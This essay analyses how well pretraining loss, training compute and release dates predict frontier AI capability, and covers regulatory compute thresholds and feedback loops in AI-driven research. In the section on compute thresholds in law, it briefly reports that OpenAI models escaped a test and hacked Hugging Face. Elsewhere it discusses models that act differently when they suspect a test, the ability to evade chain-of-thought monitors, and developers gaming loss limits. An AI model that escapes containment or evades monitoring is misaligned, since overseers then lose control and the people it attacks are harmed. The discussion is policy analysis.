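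Techkoll describes a possible explanation that three of those researchers offered in a note of 5 December 2026. They suggest that models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, and that improving this ability can raise benchmark scores while pretraining loss barely changes. OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between pretraining and effective use of output tokens. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they measure the combined effect.

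Suppose that before 2026, better pretraining adds 2 points a year to a model's score and better use of output tokens adds 12, and that in 2026 they add 10 and 4. The score rises by 14 points a year in both periods, although pretraining contributes five times as much in 2026.

This explanation's weakness is that it requires one source of progress to slow down at about the time the other speeds up. That is plausible, since a developer might move chips and researchers from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but the note presents it only as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports. The indices may also be too noisy to show a moderate change in slope within a few months.

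OpenAI's models give some support to the idea that the balance has shifted. By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, GPT-5.5, from 2026, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, from February 2025, so any large difference in ability between them must come mainly from post-training and inference compute. GPT-6.2 has a lower loss than both, which post-training and inference compute can't explain.

### Loss as a replacement for compute

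Loss reflects gains in pretraining efficiency that a FLOP count leaves out. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers loss much better than compute because these gains seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool.

Loss barely reflects the capability gain from GPT-4o to o3, which equaled about a year and a half of frontier progress at the recent rate of increase in the ECI.

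Comparing loss between developers is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one developer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other splits it into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Several OpenAI employees replied that it isn't hard to adjust for this, and they are right, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives both models the same result. But the comparison works only if both developers use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

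A developer can also manipulate its model's loss. Companies normally want the loss to be low, but under a limit they would want it to look high. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.65, and its developer mixes a little randomness into the predictions, lowering the probability of every likely token by 10%. The loss rises by −ln(0.9), or 0.105, to about 0.755. The model still ranks the tokens in the same order and is just as useful. An auditor with full access would notice this trick, but subtler ones are possible, such as leaving material that resembles the test text out of the training data. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could surely raise perplexity easily while hardly affecting the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures are even easier to manipulate.

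### The proposal to limit development by loss

Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity (a measure of loss) and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He expects current auditing methods to become less reliable and models to become more aware of being tested.

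Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, so the model would be as uncertain about the next token as about a coin toss. If OpenAI's loss was near 0.88 at the break in February 2026 and continues to fall by 0.156 a year, it will reach 0.69 in the spring of 2027. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, the same drop would have taken more than eight years.

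Nobody knows which capabilities will appear at which loss, so the proposed limit could come too late to prevent a danger or long before there is one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that no one had predicted where on the chart the existing capabilities would fall. Pachocki also referred to "other measurements", which could include capability tests, and OpenAI employees said he was not making a specific proposal.

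Stein-Perlman objects instead that developers would keep finding better methods while the limit was in force. They could then far exceed it as soon as it was lifted, and a foreign state that stole the methods would not be bound by it. Stein-Perlman would rather cap compute or require a delay before deployment. Unlike a limit on the loss of finished models, a cap on compute for experiments would at least slow the search for better methods.

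In his reply, Kaplan accepts loss as one measure among several but gives three reasons against relying on it. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change it by altering the mix of training data or the format of the test. And a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. He doesn't want AI systems to build ever better AI systems without human oversight, and a developer could move towards that with a pretrained model that stayed within the limit.

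Anthropic has an interest here, because a careless limit on loss per token would restrict it before it restricted OpenAI. But Kaplan's argument doesn't depend on that interest, since OpenAI's own models show how much capability can rise at a fixed loss. He proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and he says Anthropic will share data with OpenAI and others. These are closer than loss to the dangers that a limit is supposed to prevent, but they are harder to measure, especially if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

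## Forecasting the frontier from compute

To forecast frontier capability from compute, an analyst needs two growth rates, one for the compute used in the largest training runs and one for algorithmic efficiency. Analysts know the growth rate of compute fairly well, at least up to 2024, but have only a poor idea of how fast efficiency improves. Partly for this reason, compute-based forecasts have so far done no better than extending a line through past test scores. Legal thresholds written in FLOP are also forecasts, and they go out of date within a year or two.

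### Combining the two growth rates

Effective compute grows at the product of the two rates. If training compute grows 4× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 12× a year. Each factor's contribution is easiest to compare in logarithms:

compute's share = ln(4) / (ln(4) + ln(3)) = 1.386 / 2.485 = 56%

With efficiency improving 10× a year, compute's share falls to 38%.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute's share of growth | Growth in effective compute over three years |
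|---|---|---|
| 2× | 67% | 512-fold |
| 3× | 56% | 1,728-fold |
| 6× | 44% | 13,824-fold |
| 10× | 38% | 64,000-fold |
| 50× | 26% | 8,000,000-fold |

The same formula can test other people's estimates. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of all AI progress to algorithmic progress. If compute grows 4× a year and accounts for the rest, a 60% share implies a quite plausible efficiency gain of 8× a year. An 80% share implies an implausible 256×, so it makes sense only if training compute is growing much more slowly. If compute only doubles each year, an 80% share implies 16×.

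The first and last rows of the table use efficiency rates of 2× and 50× a year, the ends of Epoch AI's 80% interval. Their estimates of effective compute differ by a factor of 25 after one year and 25³, or 15,625, after three. An analyst who knows only that range therefore can't forecast effective compute three years ahead to better than about four orders of magnitude. Uncertainty about compute growth matters much less, since 3× and 5× annual growth differ by less than a factor of 5 after three years.

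Capability forecasts are less uncertain than this suggests. In the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 9 points on the ECI, so the 512-fold and 8,000,000-fold cases would add 25 and 64 points in three years. But the number of points per tenfold increase is also an estimate, and it has to be consistent with past ECI gains. The ECI frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. If efficiency really improved 50-fold a year in that time, effective compute grew so much that each tenfold increase must have added only about 6 points. An analyst who fits both the efficiency rate and the points per tenfold increase to the same history will forecast a gain of 42 points in three years, whichever efficiency rate is right.

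The efficiency rate matters once compute growth changes. If training runs stopped growing and nothing else changed, progress would fall from 14 points a year to about 5 if the true efficiency rate is 2×, and to about 10 if it is 50×.

### How long a follower needs

The same arithmetic gives the time a developer needs to reach the level at which the leader stands today. If it has a tenth of the leader's compute, its effective compute has to grow tenfold:

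years = ln(10) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

If both developers' compute stays constant, the follower can close the gap only with better methods. If both increase their compute 4× a year, the follower reaches the leader's current level sooner, but the leader will have advanced by the same amount.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Both developers' compute constant | Both growing 4× a year |
|---|---|---|
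| 3× | 2.1 years | 0.9 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |
| 10× | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| 20× | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |

The bottom row may be the most realistic, because methods for catching up seem to improve faster than methods for advancing the frontier. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need twice as long in every case.

Cheaper chips help a developer with a fixed budget reach a given capability sooner. The Washington think tank CNAS projected that the cost of training a model of any given capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year. A 3× yearly gain in efficiency and a one-third yearly improvement in computation per dollar would together produce roughly that decline. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach the leader's present level in 1.7 years.

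The best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months, less than any figure in the table. Distillation probably explains part of why this lag is shorter, and tuning to benchmarks may explain some more. The comparison also leaves out models that the leaders haven't released. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the index in November 2026, 7 points above its best released model, Fable 5.2. If the frontier means the most capable models in existence, followers are further behind than public scores suggest.

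### Forecasts based on the brain

The oldest compute-based forecasts of AI start from the human brain. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^13 operations a second, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to match this before 2010. He was right about the hardware, but AI programs in 2010 could not reliably name the objects in a photograph because nobody yet knew how to use that much computation well.

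In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a much more careful forecast of this kind, known as the biological anchors report. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take, with 2020 methods, to train a transformative AI model, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra considered several estimates, ranging from about 10^24 FLOP, the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, to about 10^41 FLOP, the computation performed by all nervous systems over evolutionary history. Cotra assigned probabilities to these estimates, then projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to forecast when a developer could afford the training run. The median date was around 2050.

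Two years later Cotra moved the median to about 2040, only partly because of new information about compute. Cotra had also lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, and had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough.

The assumption about spending in Cotra's report has held up fairly well. The report projected a training run costing about $1 billion by 2025, and OpenAI's final runs in the year that produced GPT-4.5 cost perhaps half that. The assumption about efficiency looks far too low. Cotra expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, which gives a 4- to 8-fold gain between 2020 and 2026. If efficiency instead improved 3× a year, the gain over the same period would be 729-fold.

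Even in hindsight, it is hard to say which anchors AI has already passed. If efficiency improves by 3× to 10× a year, a 10^26 FLOP run in 2026 is equivalent to between 7 × 10^28 and 10^32 FLOP with 2020 methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the brain's computation is of very little use to forecasters, because nobody knows how efficient the eventual method will be. His objection has held up well, but a forecast that put substantial probability on the 2030s was still more useful than the common view in 2020 that such questions were not worth asking.

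Cotra now works from more direct evidence, the measured acceleration of AI research. Her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) includes what she calls a naive extrapolation, in which superintelligence arrives within a year if that acceleration compounds.

### The jump in 2024 and a smaller model in 2025

Shorter forecasts are easier to score. Suppose an analyst in April 2024 wanted to predict the best ECI score in November 2025. GPT-4 Turbo then led with 127 points, and the top score had been rising by about 8 points a year. Extending that trend gives 141. The best compute-based forecast available would have combined 4× yearly growth in training compute with the newly published 3× yearly gain in efficiency. That gives about 10 points a year and a forecast of 143, though the analyst would have needed a conversion into ECI points that Ho and colleagues worked out only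 in 2025.

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released that November, scored 154 in Epoch AI's table, more than 10 points above both forecasts. The compute figures showed no sign of the acceleration, which came mostly from new ways of training and using models.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 provide a second test. GPT-4.5 scored 137 in February 2025, and GPT-5 scored 150 that August with less training compute. A forecast from compute that assumed constant methods would have put GPT-5 below 137. Assuming equal compute and a 10× yearly efficiency gain raises the forecast to about 141, still 9 points too low. Extending the frontier's trend gives a much closer forecast. OpenAI's o1 scored 142 in December 2024, and at 14 points a year the frontier would have reached 151 by GPT-5's release.

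The second comparison somewhat favors the line, because analysts calculated the rate of 14 points a year with hindsight. Starting from GPT-4.5 also makes compute look like a worse predictor than it is, because that model was unusually large for its ability. But an analyst who relies on compute can't avoid such cases, because the largest training run of any period may well be an outlier.

### Extrapolating from the date

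A model's release date is the simplest alternative to training compute for predicting its capability, and it takes no work to measure. While training compute grows at a steady rate, the two predictors give almost the same forecasts. They differ only when that rate changes, as it did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and in that case release date was the better predictor.

Date-based forecasts still depend on which curve the analyst chooses. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight curves, none of which used compute. They ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error in predicting the later data, then added one more observation to the early data and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

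On three of the four measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve makes little difference to forecasts six months ahead, but a hyperbola and a straight line can give completely different forecasts three years ahead.

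The winning method would also have been hard to use in advance. An analyst in early 2024 didn't know that reasoning models were coming or how steep their trend line would be. Analysts can use the steeper line only after a few models have appeared on it.

The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, as a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed much reinforcement learning at such tasks. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend could easily have gone undetected. Still, the other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check. A trend over time, like a trend in compute, may hold for these tasks but not for others.

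### If compute growth slows

Compute should predict frontier capability better than the calendar date does when the supply of chips changes sharply, for example because of a war over Taiwan or a collapse in AI investment. A forecast based only on the date would not account for the change. Nobody has been able to test this, since the leading developers' total compute has grown fast in every year for which there are good capability scores.

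A milder slowdown is likely in any case. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so their compute can still grow faster than the world's supply if they take a larger share. This can't last, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If the three companies' compute grows 4× a year and the world's 2.5×, their share will rise from 25% to 50% in a year and a half and reach 100% in three years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production, unless investment in chips and data centres, already approaching $1 trillion, speeds up further.

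Based on compute's share of progress, a fall in compute growth from 4× to 2.5× a year would slow progress by 19% if efficiency improves 3× a year and by 13% if it improves 10×. The frontier would gain 11 or 12 ECI points a year instead of 14, a difference that would be hard to notice for the first year or so.

This counts only the direct effect. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so a slowdown should eventually hold back efficiency gains as well. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model of METR's time horizon includes this effect and implies that progress slows in proportion to the growth of compute. If that growth fell from 4× to 2.5×, the pace would drop by a third, to about 9 points a year. Under OpenAI's projections of its compute, the model implies that AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

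It is too early to judge that forecast, but time horizons have been doubling faster since it appeared, which counts against it. The model also assumes that AI research cannot speed itself up without more compute, which is now one of the main points forecasters disagree about.

The compute used in single training runs could start growing faster again. Epoch AI finds that the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov expects Anthropic's next very large pretraining run, planned for January 2027, to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If he is right, 2027 will be a much better test of compute as a predictor than 2025 and 2026 were.

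### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders their best evidence so far about the compute behind current frontier models. Kaplan wrote that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP, and that many took considerably less. Sam McCandlish posted the same figures on X and said that outsiders usually guess too high.

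Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has been fast enough to account for most of the growth in capability over the past few years. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might not need larger training runs to stay at the frontier, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. He also says compute is perhaps still the most important resource in AI development, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

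These two claims can both be true if Anthropic uses most of its compute to find better methods and relatively little to apply them in any one run.

IT之家 reports that McCandlish thinks regulation should consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs. He accepted that publishing the figures would help Anthropic's competitors, but thought the question had become too important for secrecy.

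The claim that algorithms dominate is less surprising than the figures. If training compute grows 4× a year, algorithms supply more than half of the growth in effective compute when algorithmic efficiency improves more than 4× a year, and most recent estimates are higher than that. If Anthropic's frontier runs hardly grew, algorithms and post-training must have supplied nearly all of the gains.

### What the disclosure leaves out

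Anthropic didn't say which models it meant. Nesov thinks the exceptions could include Opus 5.5 as well as Mythos and Fable, and guesses that the models below the threshold include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are the strongest Claude models on sale, with scores of 179.4 and 177.4 on Anthropic's index. If Nesov is right, the best Claude model for much of the year may have been one that needed a larger training run, and the models "that advanced the frontier" with less compute may have done so only briefly or in particular fields. The disclosure would then be weaker evidence against compute as a predictor of capability than most reactions assumed.

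"Considerably less" than 10^26 is also vague. It could mean 5 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^24, a tenfold difference that equals more than a year of progress in methods if efficiency improves 6× a year.

Counting only the compute from a model's own training run may leave out compute spent on other models that helped train it. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8's ability is partly due to training on the output of the larger Mythos 5. If so, Anthropic could not have made Opus 4.8 as cheaply without first paying for Mythos 5. The statement also covers only released models, and so leaves out the three internal models in Kaplan's charts, two of which scored higher than any released Claude model.

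The largest omission is research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model, due to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, of how developers improve their methods:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

In the equation Tadepalli uses, quadrupling R&D compute while labour stays the same speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9. METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, but Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half once the growth in R&D compute is counted. The exponents are assumptions, though he says his main result doesn't depend on this exact equation. If he is roughly right, algorithmic progress depends partly on compute, and a rich developer's advantage shows up in its methods rather than in the size of its training runs. A developer's budget could then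 still help predict capability after its training compute no longer does.

Finally, Anthropic's figures describe only one company. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently than its peers. If so, OpenAI and Google may still need more than 10^26 FLOP to train comparable models.

### Compute thresholds in law

A legislator who writes a compute threshold into law is predicting that the models worth regulating will exceed it for as long as the law stays unchanged. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, as 机器之心 notes.

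Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, well above the European threshold. The threshold missed DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later and was at least as good, because its training compute was well below the limit.

Efficiency gains make such cases more common every year. The compute needed to reproduce what 10^26 FLOP could achieve when a law was passed falls like this:

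| Years after passage | At 3× a year | At 6× a year | At 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 10^23 |

The threshold in California's SB 53 may already have missed an important case. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on 10^26 FLOP. The definition of an incident may also have mattered, because the law as passed required developers to report a loss of control only if it caused death or injury. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the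 hack*).

Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. Lowering the threshold tenfold offsets 2.1 years of efficiency gains at 3× a year, 1.3 years at 6× and one year at 10×. The follower's catch-up times are the same because better methods must also make up for a tenfold difference in compute in that case. SB 53 was more than a year old when Anthropic published its figures, so on the faster estimates a threshold of 10^25 would only restore the law's original coverage.

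Others want regulators to raise the compute threshold instead. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. Epoch AI concludes from similar projections that regulators will have to cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

The two sides disagree about what a threshold is for. If the aim is to catch a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as better methods let developers reach that ability with less compute. If the aim is to watch the few most advanced models because nobody yet knows what they can do, the threshold has to rise as the largest training runs grow. A fixed threshold can't serve both purposes. Kumar and Manning also consider a relative threshold for the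 second purpose, covering every model trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. They expect it to capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year, but it would work badly if the most capable models were no longer among those trained with the most compute.

### Revenue tests and the first-filter defence

Some laws also base requirements on the developer's size. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 53 with the New York and Illinois laws, which also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

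A revenue test doesn't become outdated as algorithms improve, and auditors can check revenue far more easily than FLOP. But revenue measures a developer's ability to pay for compliance better than it measures risk. Safe Superintelligence, founded by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, raised $1 billion in 2024 before it had a product to sell. A revenue test would have exempted it no matter how powerful its models were.

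The revenue test matters for the dispute over Anthropic's proposal. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes White House adviser David Sacks as saying that a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley. His concern is reasonable as far as compute goes, because a run of that size costs about $26 million at October 2026 rental prices, which many startups can afford. But few of them would face the heavier duties if the bill included a revenue test like California's.

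*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats a compute threshold as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, and recommends that regulators update it and use it alongside other measures. Defenders of such thresholds don't claim that compute measures danger. Compute suits a first filter because a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas capability tests cost more and can't be run until there is a model to test.

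This is a good defence of having a threshold, but not of setting it high. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some unnecessary tests, but a dangerous model that it misses may never be examined. A first filter should therefore have a low threshold, and the law needs another way to catch dangerous models below it. Under European law, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on other grounds, including benchmark results and number of users, and developers above the line can argue that their model is not dangerous. SB 53 has no such procedure for individual models, but it requires a state agency to recommend changes to its definitions every year from 2027. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

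Efficiency gains are a harder problem for international agreements, which would rely on inspectors finding large groups of chips. backslashN cites Plan A, which would have developers publish their algorithms on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to make dangerous use of them. A three-month training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 43,000 H100s. If efficiency improved 10× a year, the same result would take 430 after two years, and a government could hide those in an ordinary office building. Nesov replies that the risk depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the new methods of 2026 cut the compute needed by about a factor of three, so a secret project would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it.

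## When AI systems do the research

The forecasts so far treat the yearly efficiency gain as given, but AI systems now do part of the research that produces it. If better models speed up research enough, a developer could improve its models faster and faster on the same chips, and its spending would no longer show how far ahead it was.

### The feedback loop

Better models do more research, which raises algorithmic efficiency and lets the developer train an even better model on the same hardware. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. This cycle speeds up only if the models' research output grows faster than the work needed for each gain.

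The standard model puts this balance into one number, the returns to software research, r. As Epoch AI defines it, doubling all the research done so far multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^r:

efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that the hardware stays fixed, and that doubling efficiency doubles the research they do each month. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and the AI systems work twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take this many months:

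| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |

If r is 0.5, progress continues but slows, and five doublings take 31 years, compared with less than three years if r is 2. Taken literally, the formula with r at 2 gives infinite efficiency after 41 months, which can't happen, so r must fall at some point.

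*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how an acceleration could stall if AI improves some parts of training much more than others. If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can't improve, then even making the rest free would only double efficiency. Efficiency would grow quickly until that process made up nearly all of the remaining cost, and then the rapid growth would end.

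### Estimates of the returns

Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, and Epoch AI considers them very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues show a simple way to calculate it. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, then

r = ln(yearly efficiency gain) / ln(yearly growth factor of research effort)

Research effort here combines staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, with each weighted by its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which makes r exactly 1. Other assumptions about the two rates move r a long way in either direction:

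| Yearly efficiency gain | r if effort triples each year | r if effort doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5× | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3× | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 10× | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The 1.5× and 2.5× figures, for pretraining at small and frontier scale, come from Cunningham and colleagues, who drew them from work by Gundlach and colleagues. The 10× figure is Ho's guess for all of training. Research effort may also have begun to grow much faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that fast and efficiency gains are not, r is lower than the table suggests.

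The model also assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a condition that allows for partial automation. The loop sustains itself if

r × (research gain per ECI point) × (ECI points per 2.72-fold gain in efficiency) > 1

They set r at 1 and the last term at 6.5, so one more ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps their work, they estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. On these numbers, AI speeds up research, but the acceleration would fade without more staff or chips.

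If r is higher, each gain in efficiency must have added fewer points to fit the same history, so the threshold falls less than it otherwise would. Suppose training compute grows 4× a year and the ECI frontier rises 14 points. If efficiency improves 3× a year, r is 1, each 2.72-fold gain in efficiency adds 5.6 points, and the threshold is 18%. If efficiency improves 10× a year, r is 2.1, each such gain adds only 3.8 points, and the threshold is 13%. Both thresholds are above 9%, so the result holds in both cases. But the 9% is the least reliable number in the calculation, because it rests on what engineers say about their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues also see ample evidence that it has been rising.

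### The compute bottleneck

AI systems can propose a thousand changes to a training method in an afternoon, but somebody still has to test the changes on chips. Critics of the feedback argument conclude that more research labour will achieve little unless the compute for experiments grows too. Economists express how well one input can replace another with a production function such as this one, with equal weights:

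research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × experimental compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Labour includes human and AI researchers. The substitution parameter ρ is close to 1 if labour can easily replace experiments, and negative if the scarcer input holds back the other. Suppose labour grows while experimental compute stays the same:

| Labour | Research effort, ρ = 0.5 | Research effort, ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 1.8 times |
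| 100 times | 30 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times | 266 times | 1.998 times |

With compute fixed and ρ at −1, an unlimited number of AI researchers could never quite double the pace of research. With ρ at 0.5, adding researchers could increase the pace without limit. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches the square root of labour times the square root of compute, so ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the research effort.

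Nobody knows which value is right. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from how AI developers adjusted their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments must grow as frontier training runs do. A developer could estimate the value by giving randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

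In February 2026, Ho leaned towards thinking that compute bottlenecks are strong enough to prevent a runaway acceleration, but he gave about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year.

One reply to the objection is that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, though some of the most valuable past improvements looked unimpressive at small scale. As efficiency improves, training a model of a given ability also takes less compute, so the same chips can run more tests. If hardware is fixed, frontier runs can't grow much, so there is less reason to worry that experiments must grow with them.

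Another reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. If AI systems choose experiments twice as well as people do, they learn as much from the same chips as people would from twice as many. In the example with ρ at −1 and ten times the labour, choosing experiments 2.3 times as well raises research effort from 1.8 to 3.7 times the original level, and the ceiling from 2 to 4.6 times.

### Scale-dependent improvements count for both sides

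Because some of the most important past methods work better in bigger runs, efficiency grew more slowly at fixed compute. With Forethought's doubling time of 13 months instead of 7, and the same growth in research effort, the estimate of r falls from 1 to about 0.54, and the feedback loop fades. Epoch AI makes a similar argument and adds that existing models of the loop leave it out. But it notes that the argument applies less to gains from better data, so AI systems might sustain an acceleration by building better reinforcement learning tasks.

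Forethought points out that scale dependence can also support the opposite conclusion. If each increase in compute makes new kinds of improvement possible, past progress is a poor guide to how many remain. An acceleration that began when developers could afford training runs of 10^32 FLOP might draw on many methods that have no visible benefit at 10^27. Those methods would also be easier to find at the larger scale. For example, even a badly built Transformer clearly beats an LSTM in a large run, so discovering the Transformer takes less skill there than in a small run.

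Scale dependence is therefore better evidence about when an acceleration might happen than about whether it will. It makes an acceleration less likely with today's amount of hardware, but harder to rule out later, with much more hardware.

### How well models choose experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose experiments. It uses eight new research tasks, including selecting pretraining data and defending a model against hostile prompts. On each task, the model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, does the programming. The model has 40 hours on one H100.

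Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the tasks under the same rules, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. If a model takes 20 hours to reach the score that the expert reached in 40, its compute multiplier is 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including chips, while an average human run cost $9,123, including salary. The best models' multiplier had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

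The newer models reach a good result much sooner, but the quality of their final results after the 40 hours is improving no faster than before. Measured against the experts' final scores, it doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI judge assess the novelty of 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. It found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, so the models' lack of inventions is weak evidence that AI lacks an ability that people have.

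The tasks are also easier to judge than much frontier research, because each has a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, but it is large enough to matter if real. Frontier experiments also use hundreds of chips in parallel, which TasteVal does not test.

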